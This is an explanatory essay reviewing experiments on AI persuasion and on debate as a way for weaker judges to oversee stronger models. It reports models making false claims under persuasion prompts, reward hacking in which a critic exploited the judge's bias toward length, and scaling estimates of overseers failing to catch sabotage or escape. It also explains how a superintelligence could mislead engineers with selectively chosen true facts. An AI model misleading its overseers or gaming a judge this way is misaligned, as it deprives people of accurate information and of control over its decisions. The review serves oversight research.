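In the largest experiment on how persuasive AI can be, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025, also published in *Science*). Of the eight strategies they tried, packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's values. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

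This strategy also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use it, the model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy didn't seem to make it more persuasive either.

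*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared how well an AI can persuade people of true and false claims. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and argued either for or against the theory. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts could be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger.

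A change in someone's mind was therefore almost no evidence that the AI was right. Very large changes were better evidence. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one, a ratio of about 2.3.

People can't easily protect themselves by noticing false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had three weeks' notice, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no relationship with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

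The AI seems to have won by writing more. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The engineers could impose the same limit on a superintelligence, but this might weaken its arguments for good decisions as much as its arguments for bad ones. The experiment doesn't show that the limit made listeners better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

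### Misleading people with true statements

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it was asked to argue for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect.

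A superintelligence could mislead people using only true statements, which is called paltering. A speaker can mention the suspicious facts, leave out the innocent explanation, and put two unrelated events side by side. The listener can then form a false belief even though every statement would pass a fact-check.

Suppose that 20 other regions have closed a pass like the one in the mountain road case. The superintelligence accurately describes five of them, and deaths rose in all five. If the engineers had drawn those five at random, this would be strong evidence that closing a pass is dangerous. They would get this result 28% of the time if deaths had risen in 16 of the 20 regions, but only 0.4% of the time if deaths had risen in eight, a ratio of 78. But if the superintelligence picks the five, the ratio is 1, for the same reason as when it picks which permissions people check.

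To prevent this, a rule against false statements would also have to cover misleading impressions. That would make it harder to enforce, because people couldn't point to any one sentence that broke it.

The checkable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend are also vulnerable to selection. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI chose the quotations but had no stake in what people concluded. A superintelligence with a stake could choose quotations as carefully as it chose regions. Cai and colleagues found that pointing to a real object can make AI judges less likely to reject wrong answers. On another set of images, they drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. The box marked that object correctly even when the answer was wrong. The AI judges rejected 73% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58% with one, and 50% with both an explanation and the box.

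### From today's models to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than any of these models, but it's hard to say how much more. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, and tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one. They also note that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. For the engineers, the size of the effect matters less than whether it depends on the argument being true, and these experiments give no reason to think it will depend on that more as AIs get better at arguing.

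The conditions were also unusually favorable to the AI. Most participants knew little about the subject and had only a few minutes and little at stake, whereas the engineers would have months, instruments and a professional interest in being right. Time alone might help a little. In a follow-up five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, only 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points of persuasion remained, though people may forget good arguments as quickly as bad ones.

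People might learn to judge explanations better. With practice, the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments improved from 75% to 83% accuracy without any help. Once they had improved, the quotations no longer measurably affected their accuracy, and the full explanation with its verdict and confidence score lowered it. Learning also requires finding out who was right. Marusich and colleagues told people the correct answer after every case, but the engineers might wait years to learn whether closing a pass would have caused more deaths than it prevented.

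Tools could help as well. Costello and colleagues' participants heard the case for a conspiracy theory, then had a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims. The correction lowered their belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. Jain and colleagues let their AI rate the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with quotations. Together, the AI and the people were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The first method relied on an honest AI and well-documented subjects, and the second relied on confidence scores from a system that had no reason to fake them. The engineers might not have these advantages.

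The most promising reply is to demand a better form of explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for example, would have a medical AI set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The engineers could similarly require the superintelligence to list every option it had considered and give sources they could look up, without letting it control the selection. This would help less with forecasts because, as Fok and Weld point out, even a perfect check of the reasoning can't show that a prediction will come true when the outcome depends partly on chance.

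Before relying on the superintelligence's explanations, the engineers could test whether they help people tell good decisions from bad ones. They could take 100 past decisions that turned out well and 100 that turned out badly, have the superintelligence argue for each, and show the arguments to colleagues who didn't know the results. To accept good decisions 99 times as often as bad ones, the colleagues would have to accept at least 99 of the good decisions and no more than one of the bad.

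## Do judges do better after hearing a debate?

In most of those experiments, people heard from one AI and nobody contradicted it. Studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer while the judge questions it. Researchers usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### A story the judge cannot read

To test either arrangement, researchers need questions whose answers they can check but the judge can't easily work out. Many early experiments did this by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a long story and argued over a question about it, while the judge saw only the question and whatever the debaters chose to reveal. This gap in knowledge stands in for the one between a human and a superintelligence.

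Very short debates of this kind didn't help judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, though not with GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in experiments from these years were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

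Debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the text too. A team led by Zachary Kenton found in 2024 that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the earlier gains came from fetching evidence, not from better checking. A superintelligence would also have information the engineers lacked, since it would have read traffic logs that they hadn't. But it would reason better than they do as well, and experiments that only hide a story from the judge don't reproduce that difference.

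### Nineteen corrected, four overturned

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, did not hide any information from the judges. It used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. One question paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that the government had paid for research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable.

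The human experiments had 507 participants. About half held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, each person chose between the two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

Of the 92 people in this condition, 38 (41%) were right before the debate and 53 (58%) were right afterwards. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, which is 35% of those who had been wrong. Four switched from right to wrong, which is 11% of those who had been right. A change of mind was therefore evidence that the first answer had been wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3.

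Among the 80 people who heard a consultant instead, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, a ratio of about 0.9. A change of mind in this group was therefore no evidence that the new answer was right. Yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

The final scores are less impressive than the corrections. With 92 people, the 58% they scored after debate is not clearly better than guessing or than the 49% people scored after consultancy. People who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them.

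In a larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions with GPT-4o. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were skeptical. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. The harm from consultancy was concentrated among judges who accepted the consensus, who gave up a right answer in 23% of their consultancy sessions but only 9% of their debates.

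The table shows how often judges in these studies agreed with the position an AI defended, when that position was right and when it was wrong. In a debate, one side is right and the other is wrong, so the two rates add up to 100%.

| Study and stage | Agreed with a right AI | Agreed with a wrong AI | Ratio | Belief that the AI is right, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 1.58 | 0.61 |
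| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| COVID-19 claims: before debate | 63% | 37% | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| Ten discoveries: before debate | 41% | 59% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| After debate | 58% | 42% | 1.36 | 0.58 |

The lone consultant persuaded about as many people when it was wrong as when it was right, much as single explanations did. Debate raised the ratio in both studies. But the 2.34 partly reflects what the judges already knew, and even 2.34 is far below 99.

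### When the judge is an AI

The engineers couldn't judge a debate about every permission themselves, so they might want a weaker AI they trust to do it. The October study gives reason for caution, because debates didn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the same as guessing.

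The researchers tentatively offer several explanations. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief, as a mistaken person would, but to revise it if they heard strong reasons. The models may have had trouble following both instructions. Given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. Finally, debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to them in ability, and the small models too weak to assess their arguments. People don't fit this pattern well, since they improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest.

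Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a better training signal, meaning more accurate labels of which answers deserve a reward. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with a defense from the model that wrote it, or a debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

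Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. These are the scores, out of 100, for two of the pairings on 976 programming problems.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Same models, simpler instructions to the judge | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 |
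| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-122B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 79.2 | 77.7 | 78.7 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points in the first row, and by 14.0 and 15.7 points for two pairings on logic puzzles. Debate made no significant difference for gpt-oss or for a pairing of smaller Qwen models. About half of the first Qwen gain depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions (second row).

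Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the kind of improvement the engineers need.

The pairings that gained differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A critic can lead a judge to check less, just as explanations led people to open fewer documents. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the engineers could easily test for both conditions in advance.

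A second consultant did not help as much as a critic. The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed very few verdicts. This suggests that the engineers might not need long debates, at least when one concrete objection, such as an input that makes a program fail, can settle the question.

### Debaters that have learned to win

None of these debaters had trained against the judge they were trying to convince. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer and fewer were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge about as reliable as it was at the start for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%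 with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

In early runs, though, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. If a critic defeats good and bad reasons equally often, the engineers get a ratio of 1. A word limit addresses only a weakness the researchers had noticed, and a superintelligence might find other weaknesses in the engineers.

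### A gap of 400 points

The experiments so far involve fairly modest differences in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the difference grows. They measured it with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a gap between two players into a chance that the weaker one wins:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

When two players' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in 11. The ratings for general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. There, a 400-point gap means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. Nobody knows how many points above people a superintelligence would be.

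Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which an overseer tries to keep control of an opponent. One game was debate. In the others, the overseer had to find a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, spot sabotage in computer code, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, then used them to estimate the overseer's best chance against an opponent 400 points stronger, allowing for a chain of overseers in which each vouches for a slightly stronger successor.

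| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, mostly because it is the easiest to win by luck. A judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three. If the verdict has a 51.7% chance of being right, hearing it should raise the engineers' belief from 0.5 to about 0.52. Success generally fell in all four games as the gap widened, and in debate it leveled off at about 50%.

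These numbers are extrapolations. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, and the debates used 20 questions from each of four sets. In the observed debates, more capable debaters did not fool judges more often, and more capable judges usually did better. Engels and colleagues call this promising, though they assume that the debaters really oppose each other.

Weak judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. In one pairing, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The engineers would be weak judges, so this method might help them, but it works only if both AIs are honest.

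### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they are a reasonable stand-in for the factual part of deciding whether to grant permission. That part includes whether closing the pass would kill fourteen people and whether steel cables would save more lives, even if nobody can answer those questions yet. But researchers can only score judges on questions that somebody has answered, which would exclude a superintelligence's hardest forecasts. The debaters also had no outside interest at stake, such as a data center to protect.

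The stand-in doesn't work for questions about values. If two AIs debated whether the four lives saved each year by leaving the pass open matter more than the 288 years of life lost, no researcher could mark the judge's verdict right or wrong. The October study left such questions out because changing people's values would not in itself improve their judgment.

A few experiments have tested debate on moral questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. They could measure which side won but not whether it was right. When a model could choose its side, it tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge, even if the model had earlier favored the other. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second.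 *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used the 1,000 everyday disputes that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It reports that the format of the discussion affected the models' moral judgments.

Researchers can detect some failed debates without knowing the right answer by swapping the order of the speakers. Speaking order has no bearing on whether a road should stay open, for example, so if the verdict changes with the order, the judge is not following the reasons. A verdict that stays the same could still be wrong.

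The people of the region could also decide in advance whether to count lives or years. A debate about what follows from that choice would then have a right answer, so experiments on questions with known answers would be relevant again.

### What passing would look like

The human debates pass CORNEA's official threshold of one half, since judges sided with the wrong AI 30% and 42% of the time. Consultancy fails it, at 63%. But a judge at Engels and colleagues' 400-point gap would also pass, with an error rate of about 48%, which is hardly better than a coin flip. The threshold that matters is therefore the stricter one for levering evidence.

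Suppose researchers gave judges a mix of good and bad reasons for permitting a harm, and the researchers knew which were which. Two AIs, each 200 points stronger than the judges, would debate every reason, one trained to defend it and the other to defeat it. If the judges accepted 95% of the good reasons and none of about 310 bad ones, the researchers could be roughly 95% confident that the true acceptance rate for good reasons was at least 99 times the rate for bad ones. Debate would then pass the discernible-difference test at a gap of 200 points, for reasons like those.

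Combining several weaker verdicts would take less effort. At the ratio of 2.34 from the COVID-19 study, six independent debates with the same winner would raise belief from 0.5 to above 0.99. But an argument that fools one judge is likely to fool others, so the verdicts wouldn't be independent. The October researchers sorted human judges into groups of three and took majority votes, which were right 62.5% of the time after the debate. Other judges discussed the debate with one another before giving a final answer, which made them more confident but no more accurate.

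Passing the test at a gap of 200 points would not establish that debate would also pass at 400, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with wider gaps and check whether judges accepted more of the bad reasons. They could widen the gap by using weaker judges instead of waiting for stronger debaters. If the acceptance rate stayed below 1% at every gap they could create, the engineers would have some grounds for relying on debate at a gap nobody had tested. If the rate rose as the gap widened, they would have to guess how high it would go beyond the tested range.
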